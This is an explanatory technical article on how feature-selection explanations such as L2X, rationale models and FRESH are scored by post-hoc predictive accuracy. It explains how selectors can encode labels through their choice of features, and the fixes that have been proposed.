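# Post-hoc predictive accuracy as a test of feature-selection explanations

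## Feature-selection explanations and how prediction is used to score them

In machine learning, a feature is one item of a model's input, such as a word in a film review, a pixel in an image, or a temperature reading in a patient's record. A feature-selection explanation picks out a few features as the ones that matter for a label, such as "negative" for the review or "pneumonia" for the patient. Researchers use such explanations to check models and to learn from data. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite work that exposed COVID-19 detectors relying on non-physiological signals in chest X-rays, and other work that led to a new class of antibiotics.

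Explanations are hard to judge because there is usually no ground truth about which features matter to a model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew which inputs mattered would not need to estimate it. A popular solution is to hide everything except the selected features and measure how well a model can still predict the label. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of this kind, known as post-hoc accuracy. However, the choice of features can itself reveal the label, regardless of what those features contain, and later researchers have spent years trying to fix this flaw.

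### Selector, mask, values and predictor

A selector is a rule or model that takes in the whole input and chooses which features to show. It outputs a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. For an input with three features, x = [a, b, c], the mask [0, 1, 1] hides a and shows b and c. Puli and colleagues define the explanation as the mask together with the values it shows, which here are [0, 1, 1] and [b, c]. A predictor takes this pair and gives a probability to each possible label.

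The explanation must include the mask because a value means little without knowing which feature it belongs to. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

In practice, programmers rarely pass on the pair itself. They keep the input at its full length and replace the hidden features with a placeholder, which gives [placeholder, b, c]. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) point out in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that the mask can be recovered exactly from such an input. This holds even when the placeholder is an ordinary number like zero, provided the features are continuous measurements. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) note in *Hide&Seek* that such features have no chance of being exactly zero on their own. A predictor can therefore learn to treat an exact zero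 as the sign of a hidden feature. Any predictor that receives the selected values in this form also receives the mask.

### One selection for all inputs, or a new one for each

In global feature selection, the older kind, an analyst chooses one subset of features for the whole dataset, such as the genes most useful for diagnosing a cancer, and applies the same mask to every patient. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is limiting because the features that matter can differ from case to case. Diagnostic pathways vary between patients, and an education policy may work for one group of students and fail for another. Per-input selection, also called "instance-wise" or "local" selection, uses a single selector, trained on the whole dataset, to produce a separate mask for each input.

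A global mask is the same for every input, so seeing it reveals nothing about a particular input. But a per-input mask can reveal information about the features it hides, because the selector computes the mask from the whole input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show how much a mask can reveal, using an example with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. Their selector works as follows.

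| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature: 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second feature: 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature: 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector hides 62.5% of the feature values, but no two rows look alike after masking, so a predictor with access to the masking scheme gets every label right. In the top row, the displayed first feature is 1, which means the sum could be 1 or 2. The sum must be 2 because this selector shows the first feature only when the second is also 1, but the displayed value alone doesn't contain that information.

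Oosterhuis and colleagues also prove that a selector leaks nothing about the label or the hidden features exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. Their example selector fails this condition because changing the second feature of the input (1, 1) from 1 to 0 makes it show a different feature. A selector can meet the condition and still choose different features for different inputs. For example, one could always show a patient's temperature and add the chest X-ray when the temperature is high, since that choice depends only on the temperature.

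### The formal goal and two scores

Write S for the set of selected positions and x_S for the values found there. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, state the goal of per-input selection in a form they take from Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, an early method of this kind. For each input, find the smallest S such that

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

The left side is the distribution of the label given only the selected values, and the right side is its distribution given the whole input. If pneumonia is 80% likely given the whole record, it should also be 80% likely given only the selected readings. Selecting every feature always satisfies the equation, so the definition asks for the smallest set that does. In the example of the two summed features, the smallest set is always both of them.

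The left side conditions only on the values x_S, not on the fact that a particular selector chose S after seeing the whole input. A predictor that receives a masked input has both pieces of information, so its predictions can be better than predictions based on p(y | x_S).

In real data, a small subset of features often can't match the full input exactly, so methods trade some accuracy for a smaller subset. Some fix the number of features in advance, and others add a penalty for each feature selected. For their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model trained on the full input.

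Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predictor's most probable label is the correct one. The log-likelihood score is the average, over the inputs, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. Its best possible value is 0. A predictor that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 on that input, and one that gives it 0.6 scores −0.51, though with two possible labels both count as correct when measuring accuracy. Always giving each of two labels a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, since a probability of 0.01 for the correct label scores −4.6.

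Of the two, the log-likelihood score has the closer tie to the formal goal. Ellinson and colleagues set out the derivation. Measure how far p(y | x_S) falls from p(y | x) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero only when two distributions are equal. Averaged over inputs and labels, it comes to

average of log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x_S).

The choice of S does not affect the first term. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second average, which is the log-likelihood score. Accuracy is a less strict score. For example, a subset that lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.95 to 0.55 falls far short of the goal but loses no accuracy, since pneumonia is still the more likely label.

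However, the derivation requires the true p(y | x_S), which nobody knows, so a trained predictor has to approximate it, and the choice of predictor matters a good deal.

### Three predictors that can do the scoring

One solution would be to train a separate model for every subset of features. This would take eight models for three features and over a million for twenty, so researchers use one of three substitutes.

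Using the original model, with a placeholder in every hidden position, takes the least computation because it requires no further training. But the model was trained on complete inputs, so its training didn't cover inputs like these.

A new model trained on the selector's masked inputs avoids that problem because its training and test inputs are of the same kind. But if the masks vary with the label, the model can learn which masks go with which labels.

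Another option is to train a model on random subsets of the features, hiding each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the label, so the model can learn only from the visible values. Jethani and colleagues trained their evaluator, EVAL-X, this way.

The objection to scoring masked inputs with the original model is that machine learning assumes a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. If an image classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, its training data did not include images that are uniformly gray except for a few scattered pixels. A model also won't treat a placeholder as "unknown" unless it has learned to. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, distinguishes models that learned during training to recognize zeros as missing values from models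 that treat them as actual zeros. A model of the second kind would treat a blood pressure of zero as a real reading. When accuracy drops on masked inputs, the cause may be that the selector hid something informative or that the input differs from the training data. Hooker and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell these causes apart without retraining.

Filling the gaps with realistic values can still produce a combination that never occurs, such as an infant's weight with an adult's height, if the values come from other records without regard to the features still visible.

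### Height, hair color and encoding

Puli and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a predictor learns from the masks. The task is to identify which observations distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. Their selector takes in the patient's entire record, including laboratory values, symptoms and vital signs. It shows the patient's height if the record makes pneumonia the more likely diagnosis, and hair color otherwise.

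Neither height nor hair color has any medical bearing on the diagnosis. Yet a predictor that uses the scheme can answer "pneumonia" whenever it receives a height and "cold" whenever it receives a hair color, and it will be as accurate as the best possible prediction from the whole record. It can ignore the feature's actual value because the selector's choice of feature already encodes the diagnosis.

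Puli and colleagues call this encoding. They define it formally later, but informally, an explanation encodes when it predicts the label better than the values in it plausibly could. Encoding can mislead people who read the explanation. A doctor who saw only heights and hair colors might conclude that the laboratory values were irrelevant, even though the laboratory values and symptoms determined what the selector showed.

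This explanation's score depends on which model makes the predictions. If a new model is trained on the selector's output, it would learn the scheme and the explanation would get a perfect score. A model trained on random subsets of the features would be trained on heights from both pneumonia and cold patients and would find no relationship between height and diagnosis, so it could do little better than always predicting the more common diagnosis. The original model would receive a height and placeholders for the other features. Its answer is hard to predict and would mean little either way.

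Even a predictor that accounts for the scheme cannot recover each patient's exact probability of pneumonia. Suppose that half of the patients whose height appears have a 60% chance of pneumonia and the other half a 99% chance. The predictor cannot distinguish the two groups, so it gives every patient the average, 79.5%. Accuracy is unaffected, but the log-likelihood score for these patients is about −0.51, compared with −0.36 for a prediction from the full record. This gap is a weak safeguard because it depends on the selector using only two masks. Jethani and colleagues prove that a selector with many features to choose from can also encode degrees of uncertainty, by assigning different masks to different probabilities.

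### Explaining the data or explaining a model

So far "the label" has meant the true diagnosis, but it can also mean a model's output. Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two, and they distinguish them by where the pairs of inputs and labels come from. To explain the data, we use pairs as they occur in the population, so y is the patient's true diagnosis. To explain a model, we keep the real inputs but replace each label with the model's answer. The pairs then follow F(x) p_θ(y | x), where F(x) is the distribution of inputs and p_θ is the model. If a patient had pneumonia but the model classed it as a cold, a good explanation of the data should select features that indicate pneumonia, while a good explanation of the model should select features that indicate a cold. The 2018 proposal by Chen and colleagues was meant to explain a model.

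Whether to explain the model or the data depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses this choice for Shapley values, a method that gives each feature a numerical share of the credit for a prediction. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, including its mistakes. A biologist looking for the genes that affect a leukemia patient's response to a drug cares about the disease and uses a model only to learn about it. When users have the data and the predictions but no access to the model, they can explain only the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this case.

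Switching to the model's labels does not guarantee that the selected features are ones the model uses, because a feature can help predict the model's output without having any part in producing it. In the same 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they computed each feature's credit in a way that accounts for correlations in the data, body mass index still received some because it is correlated with features the model does use. The formal goal of per-input selection also accounts for such correlations, because p(y | x_S) depends on everything that can be inferred about the hidden values from the visible ones.

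Encoding can occur whether the labels are recorded diagnoses or a model's predictions, and is if anything easier in the second case. Recorded diagnoses are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect code can't be more accurate than the best prediction from the full record. A model's top answer is a fixed function of the input, so a selector can compute it and signal it through the choice of feature. Height and hair color can then predict the answer with 100% accuracy.

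## Ten words from a film review, the original post-hoc accuracy test

Post-hoc accuracy began as a check on L2X, short for "learning to explain", a method that Chen and colleagues presented in 2018. L2X explains an existing model, such as a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. Its selector picks a fixed number k of features from each input, for example ten words from each review. Training the selector requires inputs and the model's output probabilities for them, but no true labels.

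L2X trains a new predictor network alongside the selector. This network is easy to confuse with the original model, which is the only predictor used in the post-hoc accuracy test.

### How much the selected words reveal

Chen and colleagues wanted the selected features to be as informative as possible about the model's answer. Their measure was mutual information, which for two quantities X and Y is

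I(X; Y) = average of log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. For unrelated quantities it always equals 1, so its logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. Because p(x, y) / p(x) is just p(y | x), the formula is equivalent to

I(X; Y) = average of log p(y | x) − average of log p(y).

In this form, mutual information is how much knowing x raises the best possible log-likelihood score. Suppose a model classifies half of all reviews as positive, and a feature correctly predicts the model's answer 90% of the time. The best score is −0.693 without the feature and −0.325 with it, so the mutual information is 0.368.

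L2X trains a selector to maximize I(X_S; Y), where X_S is the selected values and Y is a label drawn from the model's output probabilities. Because the average of log p(y) is the same for every selector, this is equivalent to maximizing the average of log p(y | x_S). The formal goal of per-input selection led to the same quantity, but in L2X the user sets the number of features in advance.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for each input, an ideal selector picks the k features that maximize the expected value of log p(y | x_S), with the expectation taken over the labels the model might assign to that input. If the model is certain that a review is negative, the ideal selector picks the ten words that point most strongly to "negative".

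### One network for every subset

Since p(y | x_S) is unknown, L2X learns an approximation, Q_S(y | x_S). A wrong approximation can only lower the average score. In the example above, an approximation that gave the model's answer a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 would score −0.441 on average instead of −0.325. Therefore

average of log Q_S(y | x_S) ≤ average of log p(y | x_S),

with equality only when the two distributions match. The left side is known as a variational lower bound. L2X adjusts the selector and the approximation together to push this bound up, which should push up the mutual information as well.

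There are about 26 billion billion ways to pick ten words from a text of 400, so L2X uses a single network for all subsets. The network receives an input of the usual length, with zeros in place of the unselected features. Each word is represented by a vector, a list of numbers, so hiding a word means setting its whole vector to zero.

The selector is also a network, and it gives each word a rating. Training it by small adjustments requires that a small change in the ratings produce a small change in the score. Picking the ten highest-rated words doesn't meet this requirement, because a word's rating can keep rising without any effect until the word suddenly displaces another.

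L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which adds random noise to the ratings and converts the results into shares that sum to one, instead of making a hard choice. A setting called the temperature controls how lopsided the shares are. If one of two words leads by 0.5 after the noise, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 62% and 38%. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, which gives 99.3% and 0.7%. This is nearly a choice of one word, but the shares still change smoothly with the ratings.

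L2X makes ten such draws and multiplies each word's vector by that word's largest share. The same word can win more than one draw, so the procedure picks at most ten words. After training, L2X drops the noise and the shares and takes the ten words with the highest ratings.

### Where a code can enter

The lower bound is valid only if the labels that go with the selected values follow p(y | x_S). But a masked input also reveals that the selector chose S. If the selected values are a, then as Puli and colleagues show, in general

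p(y | x_S = a, selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S = a).

Chen and colleagues wrote their bound for the right side. But the network receives a given subset S only on inputs for which the selector chose S, so it scores best when it matches the left side.

Suppose pneumonia and colds are equally common, the full record always settles which diagnosis is correct, and the selector shows height for pneumonia and hair color for a cold. A patient's height leaves the chance of pneumonia at 50%, which gives a score of −0.693. A network trained with this selector could score close to 0, well above the quantity that its score is supposed to bound from below. The bound does hold for the mutual information between the label and the whole explanation, including the mask.

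Covert and colleagues also note in their survey that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only when the new network's output equals p(y | x_S). L2X's training does not push the network toward that output. It uses joint training, in which the selector and network learn together on one objective, so any code in the selections that raises the shared score is rewarded just as an informative choice of features is. Jethani and colleagues later showed that L2X could classify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

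Ellinson and colleagues prove that this problem comes from the objective itself, so better training would not fix it. The selector that does best on inputs with blanks can differ from the one that does best on the intended goal. They name L2X among the affected methods, and in their experiments it often left out a switch feature, which determines which other features matter. They prove that a better-scoring code exists, but not that training will find it.

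The network's design also limits which codes it can learn. In the ten-word film-review experiment, the new network averaged the word vectors before predicting. Averaging discards word order, so the network couldn't have learned a code based on the positions of the blanks. It could still have learned one based on which words the selector tends to show for each answer.

### What the test compares

To compute post-hoc accuracy, Chen and colleagues run the original model twice on each test input. The first run uses the full input x. The second uses x̃_S, the same input with zeros in place of everything the selector left out. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the two runs agree on the most probable label. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) restates it as a formula, which in the notation used here is

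post-hoc accuracy = (1/N) × number of inputs where argmax P_m(y | x̃_S) = argmax P_m(y | x).

Here N is the number of test inputs, P_m is the original model, and argmax selects the most probable label. The formula doesn't use the true label, so ten words that lead the model to repeat a mistake count as a success.

The original test doesn't use the network from L2X's training either. This is a strength, because the original model never trained on the selector's output and so had no chance to learn a code from it.

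Later researchers often give up this protection by using a predictor trained on masked inputs. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), for example, reports the test accuracy of a classifier trained on masked images. Such a classifier can handle masked inputs, but it may also have learned to infer the label from the mask itself.

The objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to Chen and colleagues' version, though perhaps less to their film reviews than to most data. Their word-based model took texts of exactly 400 words, while the average review had 231, so they padded shorter reviews with blanks. The model had therefore trained on many blanks, but not on ten words scattered among hundreds of them.

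### Film reviews and handwritten digits

The reviews came from IMDB, a film website, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Chen and colleagues explained two sentiment classifiers, each about 90% accurate. The first was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. For this model, the selector picked ten words from each review. The second was a hierarchical LSTM, which processes the words of each sentence in order and then combines the sentences. For the LSTM, the selector picked one sentence from each review, and the average review had about eleven.

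A third experiment used images of handwritten 3s and 8s and a classifier that was 99.7% accurate. Chen and colleagues divided each image into 49 square patches, and the selector picked four of them.

| Data | What the selector showed | Post-hoc accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not measured |

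Human accuracy is the share of reviews for which people who saw only the selected text gave the same label as the model.

Chen and colleagues report no post-hoc accuracy for randomly chosen words, or for rival methods on these tasks, so it is hard to judge how impressive their figures are. With two labels, a model that gave the same answer to every masked review would match its original answers about half the time, if those answers were evenly split.

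The lack of a baseline can matter a lot. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) found extremely high post-hoc accuracy for every explanation method it tried on one model that classified a dataset poorly. The paper attributes this to the fact that any random words could reproduce the model's wrong answers. The film-review classifiers were much more accurate than that model, and ten words are only about 4% of an average review, so 90.8% is probably well above what random words would achieve, though we don't know by how much.

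The digit images pose a separate problem because hidden patches are set to zero, the same value as the black background. A hidden stroke and a missing one therefore give the model the same input. Ellinson and colleagues, who used the same pair of digits, note that arcs on the left side indicate an 8 when present and a 3 when absent. Hiding those arcs can therefore turn an 8 into something like a 3. A true 3 has no left arcs to hide, and the model might predict "3" whichever four patches it received. Chen and colleagues observed that the patches L2X selected tended to contain the strokes that separate the two digits, but the 95.8% alone doesn't establish this.

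### What human readers can confirm

Even so, there is a good case for the test. It requires no labels or advance knowledge of which words matter, only one extra run of the model per input. That makes it practical to score a whole test set, whereas the human study covered 500 reviews. The predictions also come from the model being explained. On film reviews, people who read the selected words usually reached the same answer as the model.

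For the human study, Chen and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each review was positive or negative from its ten selected words. Words that were adjacent in the review stayed together, so a phrase like "not good" would remain readable. Several workers judged each review, and the researchers averaged their answers.

Some reviews came out as "neutral" because the ten words carried no sentiment or were evenly split between positive and negative. Chen and colleagues counted these as neither positive nor negative when they computed human accuracy, and they don't report how many there were. If this means they dropped the neutral reviews, the 84.4% covers only reviews whose selected words leaned one way, and the figure for all 500 would be lower.

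People seem unlikely to do better with ten words than with the whole review, although Chen and colleagues also point out that 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% that people achieve with the original reviews. The 83.3% isn't a close comparison. It comes from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to fool text classifiers by changing a few words. It measures agreement with the true label, not with a model's answer, and is based on 200 reviews on which one of the attacks had succeeded. In another sample from the same study, limited to reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, people reading the unaltered text were right 89.0% of the time, even though a neutral majority vote counted as an error.

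The human study does rule out one kind of failure, at least on a large scale. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls selections "Trojan explanations" when they carry the answer in a form that people wouldn't expect or easily understand. A selector might highlight the start of a text for one label and the end for another, or commas for one and periods for the other. The workers weren't trained on the selector's output, so they had no way to learn such a code. Their agreement with the model must have come mostly from the ordinary meaning of the words.

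But people can understand the words and still be misled about where the answer came from. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call the "dominant selector" case, the selector bases its decision on one part of the text, then shows another part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. Their example is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but finds it disappointingly short. A selector that had learned to imitate human highlighting might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then show "disappointed". A reader would agree with the answer and see nothing odd in the explanation.

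The ideal selector in Chen and colleagues' theorem has a similar tendency. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, and the model labels it negative. The ideal selector shows the complaints because they make "negative" most probable. If the model had labeled the same review positive, the selector would have shown the praise. In either case, the workers would probably choose the model's original label, and the model would probably produce it again on its second run. The workers never saw the full reviews, so they couldn't have noticed what was missing.

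Human accuracy can also count against a faithful explanation. If a classifier treated "Iran" as a sign of a bad review, the most useful explanation would show that word, but most people would call it neutral.

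## Text rationales and classifiers that read the answer from the choice of words

L2X explains a model that reads the whole review, which leaves some doubt about whether the selected words influenced it. A rationale model is meant to remove this doubt. A selector picks a short piece of the text, called a rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from the rationale alone. Researchers often call such explanations faithful by construction because the predictor receives none of the words outside the rationale, although the selector still reads the whole text.

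Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, two years before L2X. They tested it on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. The model had to predict one of these ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, and show the words it based the prediction on. It learned from the ratings alone, with no examples of good rationales.

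Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor jointly to minimize

cost = (prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks,

where a break is any point at which the text passes from selected to unselected words or back. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly the cost favors short rationales and unbroken phrases. During training, the selector draws a few possible rationales for each review, the predictor makes a prediction from each, and low-cost choices become more likely. The cost depends on how good the prediction is, not on whether the words' meaning led to it.

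Lei and colleagues tested the model on about 1,000 reviews with labels showing which aspects each sentence discusses. Of the words that the model selected to explain appearance ratings, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A rival method scored 81%, 88% and 65% on the same three aspects. These are good results, but they only show that the model found the right sentences, because even a period at the end of a sentence about appearance would count as correct.

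### How a period comes to mean "positive"

Yu, Chang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) that a selector could show "." for positive reviews and "," for negative ones. Joint training can produce this code from a small accident, without anyone designing it.

Suppose half of the reviews are positive, every review contains a period and a comma, and the selector shows one of the two. At first it chooses almost at random, but it happens to show the period in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. The predictor's best estimate of the probability that a review is positive is then 0.55 when it sees a period, since 55% of the reviews that produce one are positive, and 0.45 when it sees a comma.

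These predictions now affect the selector's training. In a positive review, where the target is 1, showing the period gives a loss of (1 − 0.55)² = 0.20 and showing the comma gives a loss of (1 − 0.45)² = 0.30. In a negative review, the comma gives the lower loss by the same amount. Training therefore makes the selector show periods more often for positive reviews and commas more often for negative ones.

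Once the selector follows this pattern 80% of the time, the predictor's best outputs are 0.8 for a period and 0.2 for a comma. For a positive review, the squared error is now 0.04 with the period and 0.64 with the comma, so following the pattern reduces the error by much more than before. If this continues, the prediction error falls to zero with a rationale of a single punctuation mark.

The code works only if the selector can tell positive reviews from negative ones by itself. Training could instead lead the selector to pick words that express sentiment, such as "delicious", which also lower the loss. But those words vary from review to review, while the two punctuation marks are nearly always available and the length penalty favors them.

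A selector can signal two labels with two marks, but it would need a more elaborate code to signal a rating on a continuous scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that the selector is less likely to develop a code when trained on ratings, because ratings give it more detailed feedback. When they trained Lei and colleagues' design on ratings, 90.1% of the selected words matched the human labels, compared with 86.1% when they reduced the ratings to positive and negative.

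Yu and colleagues call this kind of failure degeneration. To look for it, they trained a model with Lei and colleagues' design to classify short passages about a beer's appearance. Its selector tended to choose color words. It chose "dark-brown/black color" from a passage praising a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". They suspect that the selector was using some colors to signal one label and the rest to signal the other. Some colors may suggest a good or bad beer, so the examples don't prove this, but accuracy was only 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full passages.

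Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) later gave a clearer example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. The same design selected a single period from a positive beer review and predicted the right label. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

### A second predictor for the leftover words

Yu and colleagues address this problem by checking the words the selector leaves out. They require a rationale to predict the label as well as the full text does and to consist of a few short pieces. A selector could meet both requirements by choosing the first word of each negative review and the last word of each positive one. They therefore also require the leftover words to predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least a margin h.

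A second predictor enforces this by trying to work out the label from the leftover words. The selector pays a penalty of

max(rationale predictor's loss − leftover predictor's loss + h, 0),

where a higher loss means worse predictions. If the rationale is a single period, the rest of the review still contains phrases like "pretty gross" and "swamp water". The leftover predictor does well and the selector pays the penalty.

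Yu and colleagues also tried a selector that receives a label predicted by a classifier that has read the full text. This selector can learn a code more easily because it already has the answer to signal. The table shows both selectors with and without the leftover predictor. The first two columns of figures are for full reviews, with 10% of the words selected, and the last two are for passages about appearance only. Precision is the share of selected words that match the human labels.

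| Selector | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision, full reviews | Accuracy from rationale, passages | Accuracy from leftover words, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original, with leftover predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given a predicted label, with leftover predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

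Giving the selector a predicted label raised accuracy by five points, almost to the 87.6% of a model that read full reviews, but precision fell by nearly 18 points. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred the worse rationales. In the shorter passages, the leftover words predicted the label almost as well as the rationale did. Adding the leftover predictor restored most of the lost precision and lowered accuracy by about one point.

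The leftover words still gave 73.6% accuracy, well above the 51.3% possible with no words. A verdict can appear several times in a review, and a short rationale can't include every mention, so this accuracy doesn't prove that a code survived. People who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original design.

The leftover predictor penalizes codes, such as the single punctuation mark and the first or last word, that leave the informative words unselected. But it doesn't control how the main predictor uses the rationale. A selector could include all the informative phrases and add a period for positive reviews or a comma for negative ones, and the main predictor could then ignore the phrases. The leftover predictor wouldn't penalize this as long as the leftover text didn't reveal which mark was missing.

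It can also miss a hidden switch feature. Suppose a note's heading determines which of two test results gives the diagnosis, and the selector shows only that result. The leftover heading and other result may not help predict the diagnosis at all, even though the heading determined which result the selector showed.

### FRESH and separate training

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, took a different approach and abandoned joint training. Their main reason was practical, since learning from sampled rationales gave unstable results and required a lot of tuning. Their method, FRESH, works in three stages:

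1. A first model learns to classify full texts, and a scoring method rates how important each word was to it.
2. An extractor keeps the highest-rated words, or the highest-rated unbroken passage, up to a fixed length.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracted text and makes its predictions from extracted text only.

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a test that predicts the label from the inputs an explanation did not select, but in Jain and colleagues' paper the final classifier sees only the extracted text. Puli and colleagues' proof that FRESH can give an encoding explanation its best score therefore concerns a different test. In their example, however, a classifier trained on the selected values would also reach the highest possible accuracy.

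Training a new classifier separately breaks the feedback loop that produces the punctuation code. The extractor is fixed before the new classifier is trained, so it can't adapt to it. If the extractor selected periods in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, those rates wouldn't change during training, and punctuation alone would give the classifier 55% accuracy.

But the classifier can still learn any regularity already in the extracted text. If the figures were 80% and 20%, it could reach 80% accuracy from punctuation. Such regularities can easily arise because the importance ratings come from a model that has processed the full text and predicted a label. Suppose this model's ratings are higher for closing sentences when it predicts "positive" and for opening sentences when it predicts "negative". The new classifier could then learn to label typical openings, such as "I bought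 this last week", as negative.

On most datasets, FRESH lost little by discarding the rest of the text. Jain and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of relevant items found. With 30% of each film review, FRESH scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that read the full text and 0.87 for the best version of Lei and colleagues' design. The loss was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where FRESH scored 0.81 with 20% of the words and the full-text model scored 0.90.

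Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the rationales and, unlike Chen and colleagues in their L2X study, included random selections for comparison. People were right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken passages and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. Most of that 92% therefore reflects how much sentiment any 30% of a film review contains. When people judged answers to questions about a text, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones.

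### Decisions made before the selection

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this a basic problem with rationale models. Users assume that the model first selects the important text and then decides. With a dominant selector, the selector predicts the answer before it selects the text, and the classifier's prediction may only repeat the selector's.

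They illustrate this with a long, mixed review that calls a book holder nice, strong and sturdy but a little too expensive. One imagined model shows only the word "nice" and predicts "positive". A user couldn't tell whether sturdiness had mattered, because the selector may have relied on words it didn't show.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much information the selections themselves carried by training new classifiers to predict each rationale model's decision from the mask, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance was 50%, the classifiers were right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54.2% for FRESH. On product reviews, the figures were 60.8% and 58.4%. FRESH's masks revealed more on a set of medical articles, where the figures were 33.5% and 38.9% and chance was 33.3%.

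Positions may matter less for FRESH, because its classifier trains on the extracted text instead of a full-length text with blanks. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to FRESH, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted each model's decision from the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On the film reviews, these counts gave 57.8% for Lei and colleagues' design and 52.5% for FRESH, compared with 51.2% when taken from the full text.

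These results fit the view that separate training weakens codes without removing them, but they don't show that the predictors used this information. Some of the information may not come from a code, for instance if the verdict tends to appear at the end of favorable reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then searches for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision. This is close to Chen and colleagues' original post-hoc accuracy test, except that every rationale has to pass. The selector can no longer determine the decision, because the predictor has already made it. But the words are only evidence for that decision, and other words may have influenced it more.

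### False correlations in clean data

Researchers had long known that rationale models could learn misleading correlations from their data. In the beer reviews, ratings for different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so praise for the smell helps predict the appearance rating. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by training on reviews whose ratings were less correlated.

Liu and colleagues show that selection can create new correlations even in data cleaned this way. The selector's choice of a word can reveal more about the label than the word itself does, which is also what undermined L2X's lower bound. For example, even if periods are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the selector can show them mostly for positive ones. Cleaning the data can't remove this correlation, because it doesn't exist until the selector makes its choices.

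In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so it showed a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned irrelevant patterns.

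The 58% probably understates how much the fragments revealed, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a model using a random 10% of the words reached 65.7% accuracy on appearance. The 95% didn't carry over to new reviews. Random selection can't encode the label, so the predictor had presumably memorized chance patterns in its training data. But joint training would reward the selector for repeating such patterns, as it did with the 55% tendency to show periods.

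Liu and colleagues then trained an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as positive, the attacker only has to select a period from a negative review. The attacks usually succeeded against Lei and colleagues' design. But a successful attack doesn't always mean that the predictor had learned a code, because a negative review may contain some praise, which could mislead a predictor that hadn't learned one.

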